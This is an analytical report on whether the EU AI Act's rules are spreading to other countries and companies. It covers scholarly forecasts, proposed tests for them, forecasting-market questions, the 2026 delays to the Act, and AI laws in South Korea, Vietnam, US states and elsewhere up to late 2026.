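Siegmann and Anderljung published the fullest set of forecasts in August 2022. They concluded that both de facto and de jure diffusion were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and assessed those parts one by one.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the bans to have little effect on companies elsewhere. A company usually obeys a ban by withdrawing the product from Europe, so it has no compliant version to sell abroad. The ban on manipulation was a possible exception. If it covered the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, companies might have to redesign them early and then use the new design everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it "far from likely" that such broad language would survive, but the final Act does ban manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. They also thought a European ban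 could make a product embarrassing to sell elsewhere. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had already announced in 2020 that they would not offer facial recognition to American police.

Forecasters were most confident that the Act would spread for products already covered by safety law. Makers of medical devices tend to sell one version worldwide, designed to satisfy both European and American regulators. Much of the development cost goes on studies showing that the device is safe and effective, and a second version might need its own. Forecasters were less certain about machinery, because a manufacturer that found the rules too strict could move its factory out of Europe.

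For software that helps to hire, dismiss or direct workers, the report gave reasons both for and against expecting the EU's rules to spread. Amazon had received bad publicity for a CV-screening tool that favoured men, so suppliers might welcome a strict standard. But the signs of a good employee differ between regions, so suppliers might train separate models anyway. Meeting the requirements might also make a system perform worse.

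Government uses were unlikely to produce any de facto effect. Police forces, courts, border agencies and benefit offices mostly buy systems for use in one country, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected them to prefer local suppliers. Credit scoring is a private business but also tends to be national. These uses make up much of the Act's high-risk list, so the forecasts for the Act were more modest than the general analysis of the AI industry would suggest.

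The report rated foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, "likely for some". The outcome depended on whether the final law covered them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required changes to the original training. A company that built a hiring product on such a model might also demand compliance in its contract with the developer. But a developer could forbid risky uses instead. In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing.

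The report predicted only a weak effect for chatbot notices and similar transparency duties, because a company can easily show a notice to Europeans alone. It also argued that if other governments adopted such duties, "California Effect" would be a better name, since California's law came first.

Some of the seven requirements seemed more likely to spread than others. A quality management system might cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain, and a company that has paid this for Europe can use the system elsewhere for little more. Companies can reuse documentation and security testing in much the same way. The data requirement, however, could force companies to build separate AI systems for Europe. The draft told them to take account of where a system would be used, and regulators might read that as an order to train on European data.

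### Turning the forecasts into tests

Nearly all these forecasts give neither a probability nor a deadline. The table gives a proposed test for each forecast, to be applied at the end of 2030. That is more than six years after the Act entered into force, and the quickest large countries took two to nine years to follow earlier European rules. Tests of company behaviour count only places where local law does not require that behaviour.

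| Forecast | Wording in 2022 | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Companies follow the ban on manipulation worldwide | "Perhaps" | One of the five largest social media companies changes its recommendation system worldwide and cites the ban |
| Companies follow the other bans worldwide | "Likely not" | No large supplier stops selling such systems worldwide and cites the bans |
| Governments copy the bans | "Unclear" | At least 4 of the 16 G20 countries outside the EU ban two of the three original practices |
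| Makers of regulated products apply the requirements worldwide | "Likely" | In a random sample of AI medical devices sold in both the EU and the US, at least half use the same software and risk controls |
| Suppliers of worker-management software do so | "Plausibly" | At least five of the ten largest suppliers apply the requirements to customers outside the EU |
| Suppliers for government and regional uses do so | "Likely not" | Fewer than a quarter of a random sample of suppliers do this |
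| Suppliers of biometric and legal software do so | "Perhaps" | At least five of the ten largest suppliers do this |
| Developers of foundation models follow the Act worldwide | "Likely for some" | At least three of the ten largest developers apply its duties to models or versions they do not sell in the EU |
| Companies show AI notices worldwide | "Likely for some" | At least half of 100 popular websites with chatbots show the notice to visitors from outside the EU |
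| Governments copy the transparency duties | "Unclear" | At least 4 of the 16 countries require such notices, and official documents cite the EU's rule |
| Governments copy the high-risk requirements | "Might" | At least 4 of the 16 countries have a horizontal AI law in force with five of the seven requirements |

The thresholds are partly arbitrary, and someone who took "likely" to mean something stronger or weaker could set them differently. Forecasters who wrote "unclear" were admitting they didn't know, so neither result would count for or against them.

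The summary forecast, that diffusion is likely for parts of the rules, is much easier to satisfy than any row in the table. Suppose the Act had eight kinds of rule, each with an independent 25% chance of spreading. The chance that at least one would spread is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90.

A forecaster could therefore be right to call some diffusion likely while every particular rule was more likely to stay in Europe.

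### Routes and countries

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that, of the four routes by which governments adopt a foreign rule, copying the EU's text would matter most. The EU would probably be the first large jurisdiction with a comprehensive AI law, and the Commission planned to promote it abroad. European language about "trustworthy AI" had also begun to spread abroad. Many of the ideas in the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in April 2019 also appear in the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries signed. This overlap is weaker evidence of European influence than it looks, because the OECD adopted its principles only six weeks later, so the two groups must have done much of their work in parallel.

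The guidelines' influence inside the EU was modest too. Member states published 17 national AI strategies between the release of the guidelines and the Commission's policy paper of February 2020. Five of these explicitly mentioned trustworthy AI, and only Malta's fully adopted the guidelines' seven requirements.

The report described international standards as a plausible way for the Act to spread, but China and the United States had begun to treat AI standards as a matter of national security and were competing to shape them. Lobbying by companies would depend on whether they first applied the Act outside Europe. The report described conditions on market access as an implausible route because the draft had no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions.

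Siegmann and Anderljung expected smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to copy the Act. They thought China was more likely to follow than the United States, because it had borrowed from European laws on privacy, competition and hazardous substances. But by March 2022 China had adopted its own rules on recommendation algorithms and proposed others on deepfakes, which left less for it to borrow. They did not expect China to copy limits on the state's own use of AI. They also thought Chinese companies were unlikely to follow the Act at home, because most of the big ones either operated only in China or already sold different products abroad.

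In the United States, they expected any influence to start with the states. California might pass a law like the EU's, and companies that had to obey it might then press Congress for a national one.

They considered a "Washington Effect", in which American AI rules spread abroad, unlikely because the United States would probably not adopt stricter rules than the EU. In 2020 the White House budget office had told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach to AI. The report's evidence on public opinion was less convincing because it compared polls that asked different questions. In 2019, 64% of Europeans in one poll said the EU had regulated big technology companies too little, while 48% of Americans in another wanted more regulation. When two other surveys asked whether AI and robots needed careful management, 88% of Europeans and 82% of Americans agreed.

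The argument about strictness also has a gap, because only the market theory requires the rule that spreads to be the strictest. Siegmann and Anderljung defined the Brussels Effect to include every route by which rules spread. A government could copy a light American law to attract AI companies, and by the same definition that would be a Washington Effect.

A fair test would be whether, at the end of 2030, more G20 countries outside the EU and the United States have modelled their main AI law on the AI Act than on an American federal law. The test for comparing China and the United States is whether China's national government adopts five of the AI Act's seven requirements for high-risk systems before the US federal government does.

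### Privacy, product liability and the CE mark as precedents

Comparing the AI Act with the GDPR was natural because both laws affect Amazon, Google, Microsoft and similar companies, and much AI depends on personal data. The GDPR already regulates some AI directly by requiring fair processing and giving people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

Siegmann and Anderljung nevertheless warned against relying on the comparison with the GDPR. To follow rules on collecting data only in the EU, a company must split its product into separate versions early in development, whereas it can meet some AI rules with a late change to the interface. The GDPR also applies to more foreign companies than the AI Act does, and its adequacy decisions reward countries for copying it. Even under the GDPR, companies sometimes kept two versions. In January 2021 WhatsApp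 introduced new privacy terms, and some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

They may still have overstated the GDPR's de facto effect, which they described as "strong". Their evidence included a 2019 student thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the rights to delete their data and move it elsewhere. Yu and colleagues later found that websites tracked visitors from outside Europe about twice as much as visitors from Germany and Spain. The GDPR is a good precedent for companies extending rights and paperwork that cost them little, but a poor one for their giving up something profitable.

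The case that foreign governments had copied European privacy law was stronger. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2012 study in which Greenleaf checked 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten features that appeared in the EU's 1995 directive but not in the OECD guidelines or the original Convention 108. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven. The AI Act had no such history to build on, since few countries had any AI law to revise.

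The EU's 1985 directive on product liability spread widely but slowly. Australia followed in 1992, China in 1993, Taiwan in 1994, Japan in 1995, Malaysia and Indonesia in 1999 and South Korea in 2000, 7 to 15 years after the EU. The directive was shorter and easier to understand than the main alternative, American law, which was notorious for expensive lawsuits and differed from state to state. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected other governments to copy an EU update on AI liability, though they doubted that anyone could tell whether companies behaved differently as a result. The EU revised the directive in 2024 to cover software, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

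The CE mark is the closest precedent in legal form, because the AI Act belongs to the same family of product-safety laws. These laws usually set a safety goal and let companies choose how to meet it. Most companies follow standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and some of those standards, including one on assessing the risks of machinery, later became ISO standards. New Zealand wrote the CE mark into its rules to help its exporters. Siegmann and Anderljung also count China's CCC mark as a descendant of the CE mark. The resemblance is limited, because China's scheme has relied mainly on certification by state-approved bodies, whereas European law lets companies certify many products themselves.

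This precedent also weakens the report's claim that conditions on market access would play no part. Under mutual recognition agreements, two governments accept each other's product checks, which saves exporters from testing twice. The EU has such agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland for certain products. The report itself says that the prospect of one makes copying EU rules more attractive. If such agreements came to cover AI, they could encourage other countries to copy the EU's AI rules, somewhat as adequacy decisions do for its privacy rules.

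### The sceptics and the enthusiasts

Alex Engler predicted a more limited effect two months before Siegmann and Anderljung published their report. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), he also expected AI in regulated products to change worldwide, because manufacturers save money by making one version. But he thought the EU would not write the rules alone, because the Act leaves the technical details to European standards bodies, which have worked closely with their international counterparts for decades. Foreign manufacturers and governments could therefore influence the standards before having to follow them.

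Among AI systems that make decisions about people, Engler distinguished international platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so it would struggle to follow European rules for only some users. Its owner, Microsoft, would then have a reason to oppose conflicting rules elsewhere. A company that builds CV-screening models for individual employers already makes a separate model for each job or language. It could follow the Act for its European models and skip expensive steps, such as human oversight, for the rest.

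Engler disagreed most clearly with Siegmann and Anderljung about chatbot notices, though both forecasts started from the fact that a notice costs almost nothing. Engler expected most websites to show it to everyone, because a separate European chatbot would not be worth the trouble. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies could just as cheaply show it only in Europe. Either forecast could prove right, because the loss from showing the notice abroad (B − A) and the cost of keeping two versions (D) are both tiny. Engler's example of websites worldwide adopting European consent requests turned out to be weak, since most sites that show Germans a cookie banner do not show one everywhere. Chatbot notices might spread further, since a cookie banner can reduce a site's advertising income and a line of text about a chatbot probably won't.

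Engler's overall forecast was closer to theirs than the words "limited" and "likely" suggest. Both expected a clear effect on regulated products, some effect on international platforms and little on government systems. They disagreed partly over definitions, because he reserved "Brussels Effect" mainly for cases where the pull of the European market lets the EU set the world's rules alone.

Bradford was more enthusiastic. In *Digital Empires* (2023), which Crum quotes, she wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She expected the EU's rights-based approach to win out over the American one among democracies, although she saw China's model gaining ground elsewhere. Her main reason was that the European approach serves citizens better. That may explain why voters would want such a law, but the long delays to privacy bills show that it is a weaker reason to expect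 legislatures to pass one. Crum points out that the book, which Bradford wrote before the EU adopted the Act, never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu expected the Act to spread but worried that its weaknesses would spread too. They argued in *Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the product-safety law it relies on gives only limited protection to fundamental rights. Safety checks work better for a toy or a lift, which can be tested against a technical standard, than for a benefits system that may treat some families unfairly. If they are right, a country could copy the Act closely and still miss much of what the EU wanted to achieve, so counting copied provisions would overstate the EU's success.

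Two other scholars whose arguments Crum summarises were more doubtful. Ugo Pagallo thought that the Act was too ambiguous to spread easily and that technology might soon make it outdated. Asress Gikay (2024) feared that it would over-regulate and drive innovation out of Europe, which would make it an unattractive model.

Crum wrote in 2025 that experimentalist governance described AI regulation better than the Brussels Effect did. He argued that privacy and hate speech were familiar problems when the EU regulated them online, whereas nobody yet knows which AI risks will matter most or which rules will work. He also thought the AI market might turn out less concentrated than the internet economy, in which case a few large companies could not spread European rules worldwide. He found the Act mostly procedural, with much left to settle later.

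Finally, he argues that regulation helps AI companies by making customers trust their products. That argument could equally support the Brussels Effect, since companies have more reason to sell the compliant version everywhere if foreign customers prefer it.

Forecasters still disagreed when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The week before, Oxford Analytica had published *EU Artificial Intelligence Act will have limited reach*. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even at home. Both forecasts could be right, because companies may follow a law that few governments copy. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes compliance by companies from copying by governments, and uses Chile as its example of a legislature following the EU.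 Few countries have copied the Act so far, as the title of CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* suggests.

### What forecasting sites asked

Public forecasting sites produce the probabilities that scholars usually leave out, but few of their questions concerned the Act's spread. One was *Will any US state announce a similar version of the EU AI Act*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The question had a deadline of June 2024, and its 15 or so traders put the chance at 8%. Colorado enacted a law on high-risk AI systems on 17 May 2024, but the question did not specify how similar a law had to be. The forecast's Brier score is 0.85, close to the worst possible, if Colorado's law counts as similar, and 0.006, nearly perfect, if it does not.

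Manifold's market *Will a Latin American country pass legislation attempting to regulate AI*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025, stood at 74%, though it had only about three traders. The law had to be "akin to the EU AI Act" but needed to address only one of five subjects, such as ethical principles or copyright. By the deadline, Brazil and Chile had not passed their EU-influenced bills, but El Salvador had passed a law meant mainly to promote AI. A forecast that the region would pass any AI law would therefore have been right, but not a forecast of a close copy of the EU's.

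The American questions had more traders. In Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, traders estimated the chances of several kinds of law passing before 3 January 2027. One kind would sort AI uses into at least two risk categories with different rules, which is the basic design of the AI Act. Traders gave it a 48% chance at first and 29% in a later copy of the page. Even 29% looks high given Congress's record on privacy, although a law with two risk categories could be far simpler than the EU's.

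Forecasters' final predictions about the Act itself were accurate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked in *Passing of the AI Act* when the EU would pass the law. The forecasters' final estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the true date. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The final forecast was 99%, and the question resolved as yes. These final figures are weak evidence of skill, because people could keep updating their answers as the negotiations finished. Siegmann and Anderljung deserve more credit for writing in August 2022 that the Act might take another one to two years. The Council approved it 21 months later.

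The best-written question came later and concerned only the United States. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI* counted a bill only if both houses of Congress passed it before 2026 and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto. It also listed bills that would not count, such as one against publishing intimate deepfakes. The consensus forecast on the initiative's site was about 4% in May 2025 and 1% that December, and Congress passed no such law. A similar question about Brazil or South Korea could list the AI Act's features instead of excluded bills.

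## 2024 to 2026: which AI rules have spread so far

By December 2026, South Korea, Japan, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan had passed horizontal AI laws, which cover AI across sectors. Vietnam's is the most similar to the EU's AI Act, while Japan's has almost nothing in common with it. At least two of the 16 G20 countries outside the EU have a horizontal AI law, a little over two years after the AI Act entered into force. The EU has meanwhile postponed the AI Act's central duties, which apply to high-risk AI systems.

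### What the EU postponed

Most duties in the 2024 Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, including those for high-risk systems used in hiring or credit scoring. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July.

| Duty | Starting date in the 2024 Act | Starting date now |
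|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Notices about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale, August 2026 for new ones |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
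| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Press reports that the high-risk duties began in August 2026 are wrong. Hajdari gave that date in a Euronews article, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, and it was correct under the original Act. Hajdari also expected that, from August 2026, companies would have to assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights. That duty now starts in December 2027, as Uuk (2026) confirms in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and most of its other rules did begin then. The European Parliament's research service, in its timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), expects the Act to be fully effective only in August 2028.

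The Omnibus attributes the delay to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, they had published one standard, on quality management systems, by October 2026.

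Some duties also became lighter. Companies must now help their staff understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A high-risk system on sale before the new dates can stay on sale without meeting the requirements unless its design changes significantly. AI in machinery moves to a separate machinery law, which must give a similar level of protection. The EU also added a ban, bringing the number of prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page to nine.

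Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real because she thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, a government that wants to copy the Act has much the same text to work from as in 2024 but must wait longer to see whether the central part works.

### Laws and bills in ten jurisdictions

The last column gives each jurisdiction's rung on the ladder (1 for any AI law, 2 for a law with the AI Act's distinctive features). No jurisdiction can reach rung 3, because the EU has no procedure for deciding whether a foreign AI law is equivalent to its own.

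| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | Risk levels | Main duties for companies | Largest fine | Link to the AI Act | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | "High-impact" uses, plus the largest models | Risk management, human oversight, notices and labels | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Similar design, with several other sources | Rung 1, partly 2; in force |
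| Japan | Passed May 2025, fully in force September 2025 | None | Cooperate with government policy | None | Little | Rung 1; in force |
| Kazakhstan | Signed November 2025, in force January 2026 | Three | Bans, risk management, labels | Small administrative fines | Similar bans and risk levels | Rung 2; in force |
| Vietnam | Passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | Three | Checks before use, data quality, documentation, human oversight, labels | Left to government decrees | Closest in structure | Rung 2; in force |
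| Taiwan | Passed December 2025, in force January 2026 | Government to define them | Few direct duties | None | Risk framework to follow international norms | Rung 1; in force |
| Brazil | Senate approved a bill in December 2024; lower house has postponed its vote | Banned and high-risk uses | Impact assessments, human oversight, rights for affected people | R$50 million or 2% of turnover | Strong in structure | None yet |
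| Canada | Bill of 2022 lapsed in January 2025 | "High-impact" systems | Risk management and monitoring | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue | Meant to work alongside the EU's rules | None |
| United Kingdom | No bill by the end of 2025 | None | Existing laws and regulators | – | None | None |
| India | Voluntary guidelines of November 2025 | None | A separate rule requires labels on synthetic content | – | Little | None |
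| China | Separate binding rules since 2022, no general law | None across sectors | Registration of algorithms, security checks, labels | Varies by rule | Mostly its own model | None for a horizontal law |

South Korea's act is the most important case because of the country's size and its record of copying European rules. It requires companies that provide AI for high-impact uses, such as hiring, loans and medical devices, to manage risks, explain results to users as far as possible, provide human oversight and keep documentation. These duties match four of the EU AI Act's seven requirements for high-risk systems. The Korean law has no close equivalent of the requirements on data quality and automatic logs, applies its main safety duties only to the largest models, and bans no uses of AI.

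The EU was one of several influences on the Korean act. Korean legislators began introducing AI bills in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the final text merged 19 bills. The act's term "high-impact" also appears in Canada's failed bill. Korea's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. California and a 2023 US executive order used the same threshold, while the EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵. This suggests that Korea took its threshold from the American rules, although the general idea of heavier duties for riskier uses probably owes more to the EU.

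Enforcement in South Korea has barely begun. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that the government is focusing on guidance rather than punishment in the first year. The maximum fine is far smaller than the €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover that the EU can impose for breaches of its high-risk duties. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised the Korean approach as a reference for other countries, so later adopters may borrow from South Korea's law without looking closely at the EU's.

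Companies are finding South Korea's AI law hard to apply. At an event in November 2026, a lawyer complained that it was unclear who owed which duties, and that the law lacked procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). In July, the industry had raised similar doubts about the definition of high-impact AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). By then South Korea had already amended the law, mainly to encourage public bodies to buy AI and to support people who struggle to use it. The government's AI strategy committee has since decided to revise the act and existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

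Vietnam followed the EU more closely. Its law requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Some systems need an outside assessment before use. An early draft included the EU's category of unacceptable risk, which the final law replaced with a list of prohibited acts. Systems already in use have at least a year to comply. Kazakhstan also has risk levels and bans that resemble the EU's, including bans on manipulation and social scoring, but its duties are less detailed.

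Japan and Taiwan have passed AI laws that hardly regulate companies. Japan's government can investigate harmful uses and advise the companies responsible, but it cannot fine them under the act. Taiwan's law sets out principles and tells ministries to develop risk rules later. A simple count of AI laws would treat these two the same as Vietnam's, which regulates companies more.

Brazil could still become the largest country to copy the AI Act's structure. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because his chamber was still drafting its text and wanted a deal with the Senate first (Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The next month, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. Copyright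 remains difficult, and at a debate in August, government representatives and other speakers wanted the law to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). The IAPP's Brazilian contributor had expected a law in 2023, almost three years ago.

Canada's AI bill lapsed along with the privacy reform the government had attached it to. In 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it kept putting off a bill. China regulates AI more heavily than most countries on the list, through separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content. A table that counted only laws covering AI as a whole would make China look almost unregulated.

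Outside the table, Peru passed a law promoting AI in 2023 and added a regulation in 2025 that prohibits some uses and classifies others as high-risk. Switzerland, which depends far more on the EU market than Peru does, decided in February 2025 against a general AI law. It plans instead to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and change its laws sector by sector. ITIF includes the AI Act among the EU laws whose influence is growing in the Global South. Vietnam, Peru and Brazil's bill support that, but they are few compared with the dozens of countries that followed the GDPR.

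More governments have adopted a duty to tell people when AI is being used, or to label what it produces, than any other AI rule. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan included this duty in their AI laws, while China and India have separate rules for it. China required labels on some synthetic content from January 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act, so the similarity between these rules and the EU's is poor evidence that the EU caused the spread.

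### American states and the fight over federal rules

American states have taken up different parts of the subject.

| State | Law | Main duties | Largest penalty | Nearest part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Signed May 2024, start moved from February to June 2026 | Prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and assess their impact | $20,000 per violation | High-risk duties |
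| Texas | In force January 2026 | Do not build AI to incite self-harm or crime; no social scoring by government | $200,000 per violation | Bans |
| California (largest models) | In force January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | General-purpose models |
| California (AI content) | Start moved from January to August 2026 | Put hidden marks in content and offer a detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day | Marking duty |
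| New York | Signed December 2025, starting January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | $3 million for repeat violations | General-purpose models |

Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, was the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. Like the AI Act, it used the term "high-risk" and gave separate duties to the companies that develop systems and those that deploy them. A California bill used the word "deployer" in January 2023, before the European Parliament voted to put it in the AI Act, so Colorado may not have borrowed the word from the EU. Colorado's legislature postponed the law while arguing over how to narrow it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

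California and New York instead regulate the developers of the largest models, as the EU does in another part of its Act. All three drew on safety policies that the leading AI companies had already published, so the companies may have influenced the lawmakers more than the lawmakers influenced one another. California also moved the start of its marking law to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began. Its legislators probably chose the date with the EU in mind, but they had passed the law in 2024.

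Large technology companies sought federal action, as Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested they might once states legislated, but at first most of them wanted to stop state laws and have few federal rules replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The *New York Times* called this defeat a blow to the industry in a headline cited in the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. Companies were also reacting to hundreds of state bills, and neither Colorado's law nor California's law on the largest models was yet in force.

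That November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but this one threatened states' federal broadband funding. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat influenced Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills. However, the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to name the state laws it considered onerous, and the number of state bills kept rising.

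The federal proposals of 2026 contain more regulation. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would block some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

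The companies' campaign resembles the chemical industry's 2016 support for a single national standard more than the lobbying in Bradford's theory. The American drafts are closer to California's law on the largest models than to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

### How delay and American pressure affect copying

Governments can copy the EU's AI law even when the EU delays applying it. South Korea and Vietnam both partly followed that law. South Korea's high-impact duties began more than 22 months before the EU's main high-risk duties are due, and Vietnam's began 21 months before.

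Delay does weaken other reasons to copy. A government cannot learn from the results of rules that nobody has had to obey yet, and a cautious legislator can point out that even the EU was not ready. Exporters have less reason to lobby for similar rules at home because they do not yet pay to comply in Europe. Countries with small civil services will also have to do without the technical standards, which would save them work.

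The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers in August 2026, and by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, as Uuk reports. So other governments can start to learn how these rules work in practice.

American trade policy is another reason for caution. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That November, South Korea promised in a trade agreement that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. A country that copies the AI Act risks a dispute with the United States, and the EU offers nothing in return comparable to an adequacy decision under its data protection law.

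However, South Korea brought its act into force two months after that promise, and Vietnam passed its law while negotiating its own trade deal with the United States. American pressure may help explain why the Korean government is slow to impose fines, but Korean companies had also asked for time, and the two effects are hard to separate. The missing standards are enough to explain the EU's own delay, though American complaints can only have made the delay easier to agree on.

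The EU is still trying to export its approach. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, European officials renewed their push for a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) still counts Europe as one of the three leading powers in digital governance, with the United States and China.

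China is promoting an alternative to EU rules through its World Digital Organization, which works on rules for data, AI and digital trade. *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* (Decarolis, 2026) reports that the organization has more than 200 members from over 40 countries. These include companies, universities and banks, so the figure does not mean that 40 governments have accepted Chinese rules.

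### Companies that cite the Act

The most widely reported evidence of de facto diffusion comes from a 2026 report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. *Responsible AI in practice* examined what almost 3,000 companies had published about their use of AI. Of these companies, 13% said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those cited the AI Act. Hajdari gives the number of companies examined as 2,973 and adds that 47% of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU.

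Each percentage applies to a smaller group than the one before:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 ≈ 205 companies citing the Act, and 205 × 0.47 ≈ 96 of them based outside the EU.

So about 3% of the companies in the data were outside the EU and cited the Act. Around 34 of these, or 35%, were American. The 47% is also a poor measure of the Act's appeal abroad unless we know how many of the 2,973 companies were based outside the EU. If 80% were, about 4% of non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with 18% of EU companies.

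A company may also cite the Act as an inspiration, or as something its lawyers are watching, without changing any of its products. The foundation and UNESCO found that companies described policies and committees more often than working controls. Only 12.4% of all the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. When the researchers collected the data, the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so nobody could have observed full compliance with them.

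The Act binds foreign companies that serve the EU market. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing it have no legal obligation to follow it, but she confuses where a company is based with where it does business. Her own article notes that many of the American companies in the data have a large European business. Greenleaf, in Privacy Laws & Business, treats this extraterritorial reach as separate from other kinds of Brussels Effect. A Californian software company that follows the Act for its French customers is obeying EU law. De facto diffusion begins when the company gives customers in Ohio the same protection, and the data do not show how often that happens.

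이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, found much the same distinction in South Korea. When the EU's transparency duties began in August 2026, people in the industry expected little extra effect at home, where the Korean act already applied, but thought companies expanding abroad would need to prepare.

### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Parliament timeline, signing it does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

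By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

The safety chapter calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, before release. A company normally trains one model and sells it worldwide, so testing it for Europe covers other customers too. This is the strongest case for a de facto effect, but the practice predates the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies for their most capable models by May 2024, and California has required such policies by law since January 2026. The EU's main contribution may be to make it harder for companies to abandon these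 commitments.

### Products that differ in Europe

Companies have often delayed or withheld new AI features in Europe. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, a delay Apple blamed on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its plans for using personal data, then introduced a more limited version in 2025. It also excluded EU-based companies and individuals from the licence for some Llama models that work with images, citing unpredictable regulation.

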